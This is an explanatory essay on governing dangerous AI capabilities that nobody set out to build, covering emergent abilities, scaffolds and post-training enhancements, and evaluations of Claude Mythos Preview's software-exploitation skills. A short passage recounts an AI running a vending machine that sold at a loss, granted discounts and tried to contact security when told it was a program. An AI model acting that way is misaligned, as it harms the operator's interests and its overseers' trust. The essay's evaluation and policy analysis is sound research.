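# Governing dangerous AI capabilities that no organization set out to build

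## Background: how a capability can exist without anyone planning it

In AI governance, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm if someone used or misdirected it. The usual example is finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine such abilities, including deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons, building new AI systems and spreading to other computers. The paper describes extreme harm as roughly tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on a similar scale. Its list omits browsing the web and understanding text, although both would help in most of the scenarios that concern the researchers.

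Some organizations deliberately pursue dangerous capabilities, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that a developer can also end up with them "without actively seeking" them. Understanding how this happens requires knowing roughly how these systems are developed.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and training sets them. During pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is close to zero when the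 model gave the correct token a probability near one, and grows very large as that probability approaches zero.

Training goes on for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

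The penalty used in training measures errors in predicting the next word and has no separate term for translation, chess or chemistry. The algorithm strengthens whatever internal patterns improve prediction, regardless of what else they can be used for. A model that has picked up how a computer program works will predict the program's next line better than one that has picked up only what code looks like. Developers want a helpful and accurate product, but Bengio and colleagues note that this goal only partly aligns with predicting the next word.

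Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then refine it. They may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Human raters may judge the outputs, or a program may check them automatically, for example by verifying a mathematical answer.

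A finished model is one component of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and other software. Software called a scaffold can turn a model into an agent without changing the model's weights. The scaffold splits up tasks, calls tools, stores notes and checks results. It gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a request, such as to open a web page. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

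Tools, scaffolds, better prompts and further fine-tuning all count as post-training enhancements, meaning techniques that improve a model after its main training.

### Who makes what

A frontier developer is an organization that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few exist because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An integrator is anyone who builds a working system from models, tools and software made by others. Integrators can include a start-up with a coding assistant, a hospital, a criminal group or a student. A company can be both a frontier developer and an integrator.

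An integrator's options depend a good deal on how the developer released the model. Many models stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and cut off users. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The developer cannot recall such a model, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

The stakes are highest for transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition specifies the size of the effect but not the kind of system that produces it, so either a single model or a large assembly of ordinary ones could qualify.

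### Three routes

An ability can arise as a by-product of general training. A harmless example is maze solving by Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the white path to a green one. Nobody had trained it to solve mazes, yet it solved 78% of five-by-five grids within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, announced about five months earlier. The public service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt, and that model might have been solving the mazes, so the researchers checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve them from the picture. Because Veo 3 was allowed ten attempts, the result is stronger evidence that the ability exists than that anyone could rely on it.

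An assembled capability arises differently, when components are joined to do something none of them could do alone. Suppose a language model sets up word problems correctly but makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers, while a pocket calculator multiplies perfectly but cannot read. If a few lines of software connect them, the pair can solve word problems with long numbers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, between inherent capabilities, which lie in the AI itself whether or not anyone trained for them, and extrinsic capabilities, which it gains through external tools. Extrinsic capabilities grow as the tools improve, so a system can become more capable even if its model hasn't changed since release.

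Abilities can also arise when many agents interact. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs, each produces a name, and the pair succeeds if the names match. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), which simulates the game with response patterns taken from four language models, rewards each agent only for matching its current partner and never for agreement across the whole population. Agreement across a population can emerge all the same. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that groups of agents running on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, settled on shared names spontaneously. The groups also had leanings. Offered Q and M, all 40 runs ended on M. (Offered F and J, 24 of 40 ended on F, which a fair coin could easily have produced.)

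A common vocabulary belongs to the group, so an examiner who tested one agent alone would not find it, although it is a modest achievement and perhaps closer to a habit than a skill. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "collective capability" for effects of wide deployment that nobody can predict by studying the model. Strictly, a collective capability is an assembled capability whose parts are agents. It deserves separate treatment because agents that meet on a network may combine without anyone deciding that they should, whereas someone has to connect a calculator to a model.

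### How unplanned is unplanned?

In the weakest sense, calling a capability "unplanned" means only that nobody intended it. A developer who trains a model to write and debug code may know that the same skill helps to find security flaws, a connection that *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains. The developer did not intend this second use but should expect it.

Sometimes nobody foresaw the ability either. A model's average prediction error tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, but acknowledges that researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps. A developer might therefore forecast the average error quite well without being able to predict which skills the model will gain.

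A released model can also have an ability that nobody knows about. Users discovered that a language model became much better at solving problems when asked to reason step by step, with no change to the model itself. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe performance, which can understate competence. Elicitation, the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, is therefore important. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research needs, notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after deployment.

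These conditions do not always occur together. A developer may expect an ability and still miss it because its testers used a poor scaffold. Another may be surprised by an ability but catch it a month before release, which is a far better position to be in. Whether an ability was foreseeable may also matter legally. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a statute on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". This includes risks that a developer did not foresee but could have, but it would seem to exclude an ability that no one could reasonably have anticipated.

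Many capabilities that come from combining a model with other tools are planned by whoever combines them, but not by the model's developer. For example, someone who connects a model to a debugger to find software flaws has planned the resulting ability, even if the developer has never heard of the project.

### Capability, behaviour and misuse

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents* how Anthropic put its AI model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie. When someone told Claude it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

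Nobody planned any of that behaviour, but it revealed no real new capability. A capability is something a system can do, while behaviour is what it actually does. Researchers call a standing tendency to behave in some way a propensity. A model can have a dangerous capability that it never uses, and a model with ordinary abilities can behave very strangely.

Misuse of a planned capability is a separate problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a case in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was built to search for molecules with chosen properties, and the researchers had only reversed the goal of the search. The paper excludes such narrow systems from its proposals, on the grounds that harms a developer intends or can foresee suit more targeted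 regulation.

Real cases mix these categories. A user can misuse an ability the developer never planned, and an agent can use one harmfully without anyone intending harm. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) adds structural harm, in which the system works as intended and its operator means no harm, but the setting leads to harm. Shevlane and colleagues simplify some of this with a rule of thumb, which is to treat a system as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or badly aligned. Because the rule focuses on capability, it is only as good as the available knowledge of what the system can do.

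### Someone to address and a moment to act

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law in the field. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes regulators can trace a risk to a single technical product, assess it at a fixed time and attribute it to actors the law has named in advance.

When a capability arises as a by-product of training, it is fairly clear who should be subject to the rules, because one organization trained the model. It is harder to decide when to intervene. Before training, nobody knows exactly what to look for. Tests before release catch only the capabilities that testers manage to elicit, and once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can take it back.

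Assembling a system from separate parts weakens both. The model may have passed every test fairly, and the ability appears only when someone connects the last part. The model developer, toolmaker and integrator each hold a piece of the relevant knowledge. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and observe that the outside firms whose tools agents depend on are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.

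Capabilities that arise from interaction among agents are even harder to govern when the agents belong to hundreds of owners. There may be no date on which anyone released the group, and no single owner has the information needed to see what it can do. If one company runs all the agents, that company can answer for them.

Lawmakers have mostly tied AI rules to the computing power used in training and to the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a very large amount of training compute as an initial way to identify models that might have dangerous abilities, and legislators have since attached duties to compute thresholds. California's statute covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute frontier models, with a separate category for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

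Both handles apply to training. Goemans and colleagues expect this to matter more as a growing share of progress comes from scaffolds, extra computing power at the time of use, and restricted data. They acknowledge the main objection, that many of the best-known demonstrations of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier, so the base model may still determine what is possible. They reply that even if frontier models remain the most capable, more people can reach a dangerous level as widely available models improve. If the objection is right, rules aimed at training will catch much of what matters, even when the capability appears later. Otherwise, an integrator that has never trained a model could have a dangerous capability but no duty under either handle.

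## Abilities that appear as by-products of general training

Pre-training rewards any skill that improves prediction, and web text contains many examples of people carrying out tasks. One page has a French sentence followed by its English translation, and another has a long article followed by a one-line summary. Learning to translate and summarize therefore improves a model's predictions, even though nobody asked for either skill. No developer could list all such skills beforehand.

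GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, gave early evidence that abilities can appear as by-products of general training. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained it on millions of web pages and found, as reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, that it began to translate, summarize and answer questions "without any explicit supervision". On CoQA, a test of questions about a document, it scored 55 out of 100 for how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. That matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, although GPT-2 had used none of the test's 127,000+ training examples.

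GPT-3, released in 2020, worked much as GPT-2 did but had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead of 1.5 billion. OpenAI trained it on 570 gigabytes of text, up from 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report. The extra size made the model more flexible. If a user put a few worked examples of a new task into the prompt, GPT-3 would often continue the pattern with no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared its performance with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models improved more when given many examples than when given none. Workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data.

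Once a model can pick up tasks from its prompt, its developer no longer has a complete list of what it can do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

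### Sudden abilities or sudden measurements

An ability can improve suddenly or gradually, whether or not developers deliberately trained for it. Even a by-product can improve so gradually that every developer sees it coming.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their graphs, performance stays near chance as training compute grows, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models trained with less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP got almost no simple arithmetic problems right. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP before they improved on the same test. The compute required therefore varies between model families, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could reduce it.

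Even a model's own developers can badly misjudge what more scale will do. Word in Context tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in its setting. When given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the next-word objective was the problem and suggested a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

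Some techniques for improving models also work only at large scale. Asking LaMDA to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on instructions made models worse if they had been trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less, but improved those trained with 10²³ FLOP. A developer who tried either technique only on a small model might have concluded that it was useless.

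*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, because an all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look like a leap. For example, if an answer has 10 tokens that must all be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 then raises the success rate from 0.1% to 11%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95, an improvement half as large, raises the success rate from 11% to 60%.

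Addition in GPT-3 fits this account reasonably well. Ganguli and colleagues report that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit sums right, a 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full model got 80%. If each answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have risen from below 0.22 to 0.43 and then 0.93, which is still steep but much less abrupt. Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues found gradual, predictable improvement when they rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct.

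Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the prediction penalty was already falling in small models whose scores had not changed. But they also saw scores jump on classification tasks, where errors cannot multiply over a long answer.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that harder case on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three still improved markedly only after the training loss (the average prediction penalty) fell below a threshold. The paper therefore defines emergence by loss instead of model size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower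 loss have it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem with a sharp limit, because a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, needs a minimum number of layers to solve it at a given difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appeared simultaneously on several continuous measures. These results come from small models, so they show that real jumps can happen, but not how often they happen in frontier models. The metric explanation probably accounts for many of the famous graphs, particularly those for tasks that require long exact answers, but not all of them.

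Even where the argument that sudden jumps in ability are an artifact of scoring is right, it is more reassuring to forecasters than to potential victims. A forecaster can watch *p*, the probability of getting each part of an answer right, rise long before whole answers start coming out right. But harm may also require every step to succeed. A plan with 32 steps works 0.08% of the time if each step succeeds with probability 0.8, 19% of the time at 0.95, and 72% at 0.99. In that case, the sudden rise in completed plans would be a real rise in danger rather than an artifact of scoring.

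Someone who can try a task 20 times, with an 11% chance of success each time, has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, so danger may begin well before a model becomes reliable. How much earlier depends on how much each failure sets them back and whether anyone notices it.

### Forecasting a particular ability

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a model's overall loss is easier to predict than its specific skills, much as seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Each task is a tiny part of everything the model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. In one of their examples, which used a set of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a problem rose from 6% to 13% when the number of parameters roughly doubled, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

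Recent work has partly closed this gap. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes task-specific scaling laws as substantially noisier and less reliable than those for loss. One reason is that post-training can cause large differences in performance among models that used similar amounts of compute. The paper therefore estimates a high quantile of the scores that varied models reach after post-training, rather than a single expected score. This upper boundary is more useful for safety because the best-refined model is the main concern. Estimating it still requires a benchmark for the ability in question.

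*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks for a precursor that appears during training before the ability does. To count false alarms, the researchers also trained networks in which they had prevented the ability from developing by removing the necessary data or changing the architecture. In simple artificial languages, the precursor produced no false alarms in ten such runs. The researchers then designed a language to cause false alarms by making the precursor useful in its own right, and it produced them in all ten runs. A combined signal based on the mechanism behind the ability produced none in either setting.

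Ten runs without a false alarm could still occur if the true false-alarm rate were about one in four, so the success is less certain than the failure. The failure shows that a warning sign that works in one setting can be worthless in another unless researchers understand why it works. They understand how a frontier model finds software flaws far less well than they understand a toy language.

### Claude Mythos Preview

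On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it declined to release to the public, largely because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations received access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they note also make the model better at repairing flaws.

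Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found flaws in the web browser Firefox 147 but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. The model had to choose a promising flaw and use it to run code that the browser should have blocked.

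The test gave the model the flaws, so it measured only exploitation. It also left out important defenses, including the sandbox that isolates a browser's processes from the rest of the computer. Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, so they show reliability on a narrow target more than breadth. When Anthropic reran the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

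Broader tests support the same conclusion. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws that university researchers assembled with contributions from several AI companies. Each model had two hours per task, with certain security protections switched off.

| Test | What it measures | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Reported by |
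|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Turning supplied flaws into working attacks | 2 of several hundred | 181 of 250 | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitGym | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Cheng and colleagues |

The results in this table seem to illustrate the dispute over metrics. The newer model does solidly better on CyberGym, but on the other two tests it appears to have a different level of ability altogether. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, which is roughly the first stage of an attack, and a complete attack needs several further stages to succeed. Small gains at each stage could multiply to produce much of the difference, though the tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

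ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, gives partial credit by dividing an attack into 16 abilities and checking each separately. Cheng and colleagues report that all the models could trigger the flaws and that models from Opus 4.6 onward made some progress beyond that. They also report a sharp drop in success at a later stage, which only Mythos Preview could pass reliably. Partial credit would have shown that models were getting closer to a complete attack, but not when they would achieve one.

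The main outside evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two sorts of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built simulated company networks in which an attacker must link many steps. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

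Mythos Preview did not complete the second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. Neither network had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

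A few weeks later the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts at "The Last Ones" and three of ten at "Cooling Tower". According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had received this stronger version on April 7. The first published government figures therefore understated the capabilities of the model that organizations were already using. Test results apply only to the checkpoint tested, and a new checkpoint released under the same name can matter as much as a new product.

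Forecasts also underestimated how quickly these abilities would improve. The institute measures the length of a security task by the time a human expert would need, and tracks the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and then both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the faster trend by a wide margin. The exact margin is hard to tell because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks, and the suite contained only six that would take an expert eight hours or more.

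Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, and the evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 baseline in May 2026, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognize several of the ones Anthropic showcased.

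Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is by itself poor evidence that the model is dangerous. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that the company was short of computing power and charged its partners five times the price of Opus 4.6. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 over fears of misinformation that turned out to be overblown. Mythos Preview's test results are a better reason to take it seriously. Anthropic has since released a successor, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better on security benchmarks.

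### How far "not trained for it" holds

A developer can avoid "explicitly" training a model to attack software and still train it intensively to write, run and debug code, which also helps it find security flaws. Rewards for passing automatic checks on code would strengthen persistence and careful reading of unfamiliar programs, which an attacker also needs. Exploiting software flaws is closely related to the coding ability Anthropic wanted, much more closely than translation was to predicting web pages.

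The training data weaken the claim further. Anthropic describes them only in general terms, as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. Carlini and colleagues disclose in a footnote that Mythos Preview, when asked to exploit certain known flaws, sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. The model had probably seen worked examples of exploiting flaws during training, even though nobody explicitly taught it to do so.

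Memory cannot explain all of the model's success, because it also found flaws that nobody had reported. Carlini and colleagues moved from benchmarks of old flaws to searches for new ones to rule out recall. But finding an unknown flaw rules out only recall of that flaw. Someone who has studied a thousand old cases will also do better on a new one, and the researchers describe the model's techniques as well understood, even where the flaws were new.

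Outsiders can measure what the model does much more easily than they can determine where the ability came from. Anthropic's account fits a wider pattern. The company's index of general capability, which combines hundreds of benchmarks, rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the comparison starts. GPT-5.5, from a different company, also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. General progress in coding could naturally explain why two developers would reach similar security skills at about the same time, but so could dedicated security training at both companies, and neither the index nor the institute's tests can show which explanation is right.

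The ability was unintended, but it came with some warning. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on March 6 that they expected models to get better at writing exploits. An early version of Mythos Preview had already been in internal use since February 24, so their prediction is weak evidence of foresight. The trends they cite are better evidence. Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on one security benchmark and in four months on another, so Anthropic had good reason to expect more skill of this kind, though not so much of it so soon.

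Anthropic deliberately trained a more capable general model, saw early in training that it would probably be strong, and held a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company. The ability to break into software was not a separate goal, and Anthropic had no obvious way to avoid it while still pursuing a model that could repair software well. But Anthropic alone controlled the model, and its staff had six weeks to test it between the first internal use and the public announcement. During that time, the company decided to restrict the release, which its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require.

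## Adding ability after training with tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Anthropic could choose who used Claude Mythos Preview, but no developer can list everything its customers might connect to a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the post-training enhancements available at the time into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among solutions, and better data.

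### Five kinds of enhancement

Teaching a model to use a tool usually takes examples of the tool in use. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 6,200 recorded demonstrations of people answering questions with a web browser. The fine-tuning used about 0.01% of the compute of pre-training and changed the weights slightly, and afterwards the model could look up facts it had never learned.

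Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A user can put solved examples before the question, or ask the model to reason step by step (chain of thought). Prompting requires no further training, but each answer takes more computation because the model reads or writes more text.

A scaffold can direct how a model searches for an answer. With Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several first steps and rates them. The scaffold then continues from the most promising one and backs up when a path fails. Solving one problem this way can take over 100 times the compute of a single step-by-step answer. Scaffolds can also connect a model to equipment. Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry system in which several copies of GPT-4 searched the web, read the documentation for a liquid-handling robot and wrote code to run it. Given a one-line request to synthesize ibuprofen, the system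 could develop a procedure and write the robot's instructions.

Another approach is to generate many answers and choose one, most simply by majority vote. Developers can also fine-tune a copy of the model as a verifier, which estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. Training a verifier takes little compute, but the system must then generate and rate perhaps 100 answers to every question. Verifiers improve if people mark each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. One project that did this needed 800,000 marks, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

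Better data means better examples for fine-tuning. Ordinary programs for cleaning web text often strip out mathematical symbols. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific text with the symbols kept in. This was the most expensive fine-tuning in the review, but it didn't increase the cost of each answer.

These kinds differ in the access they require. Anyone who can send text to a model can write prompts, build a scaffold or take a majority vote among its answers. Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a developer's service that lets customers train the model, and such services usually allow only some training methods.

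### Converting gains into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a trivia test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement an enhancement brings, and the calculation has four steps:

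1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C*, and measure its score *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C* but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide to get the compute-equivalent gain, *C′/C*.

The third step is the hard one, because few developers train the same model at many sizes. A shortcut works when a small model with the enhancement beats a large one without it. In that case the large model's compute was not enough to reach *p\**, so *C′* must be larger. Dividing the large model's compute by the small one's therefore gives a lower bound on the gain.

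For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning added about 10¹⁹, or less than 0.1%. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a much larger model trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to multiplying the training compute by more than about 20. On another group of question-answering tests, Toolformer beat only a smaller rival, which puts the gain above 7. The translator did not significantly improve translation, so the gain there was about 1.

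The table gives one example of each kind. LATS is a scaffold that searches through possible actions and has the model reflect on its failures. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.

| Enhancement | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | about 0.1% | the same | from about 1 to above 20 |
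| Chain of thought (prompting) | none | about 10 times | above 9 on many tests |
| LATS (scaffold) | none | about 80 times | above 10 on a programming test |
| Verifier (choosing among solutions) | about 0.05% | 200 times | above 26 on a mathematics test |
| Minerva (better data) | about 10% | the same | about 5 in science, above 67 in mathematics |

Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5 and many had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. These figures are dated because they describe GPT-3, PaLM and the first versions of GPT-4, and developers have since built some of the techniques into their models.

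These estimates are rough even as a record of past gains. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, whose authors had reason to choose tests that made the techniques look good. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in training data and design, so tools may not explain all of the difference in their performance.

A gain can also be large because extra training compute barely raises scores on the task, which makes *C′* enormous even for a small improvement. For Minerva with majority voting, one estimation method gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these estimates implausible. When they recalculated the gain from chain of thought using newer models, it was much smaller.

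It is also unclear how the gains combine. Multiplying the figures for Toolformer and the verifier would give 520, but both help with mathematics and would fix some of the same problems. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns. The measure has no meaning for the chemistry robot, because no amount of training lets a language model move liquid between tubes on its own. The same is true of many assembled capabilities, including some of the most worrying ones.

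These problems don't overturn the review's broad conclusion that small expenditures after training can bring large improvements on particular tasks. Because of this conclusion, Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer when judging test results, and warned that rules for large training runs would miss cheap enhancements.

### What scaffolds add to recent models

In an early experiment, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found much less room for outsiders to improve a well-trained model. It tried versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that included programming, repairing servers and answering questions. With a basic scaffold, the version that had only been pre-trained succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's refinements raised this to 30%, about as large a gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model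 that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Two publicly available agent programs did worse than METR's simplest one.

METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, left several obvious techniques untried, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Even so, the result suggests that whoever first turns a raw model into a competent agent, usually the developer, gets much of the easy improvement.

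Specialized builders later did better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, to compare the strongest model of the day in a basic loop with the strongest agent anyone had built around a model. The comparison covers models released up to October 2025. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a basic loop did not match the best agent from the previous generation. For this kind of work, a good integrator could therefore reach the next generation's basic-loop performance before those models were released.

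The two lines have since moved closer together. AISI suggests this may be because scaffolds matter less for newer models, the benchmark is nearly exhausted, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with the latest models.

The choice of scaffold still affected scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the same problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the scores of the models it retested improved significantly. Because it changed all three at once, we don't know how much the scaffold contributed.

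Soon afterwards, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which usually means that problems or solutions have leaked into training data. Contamination could explain part of the apparent convergence. A model that has memorized a fix needs little help finding it, so scaffolds could add less to benchmark scores even if they helped just as much on new problems.

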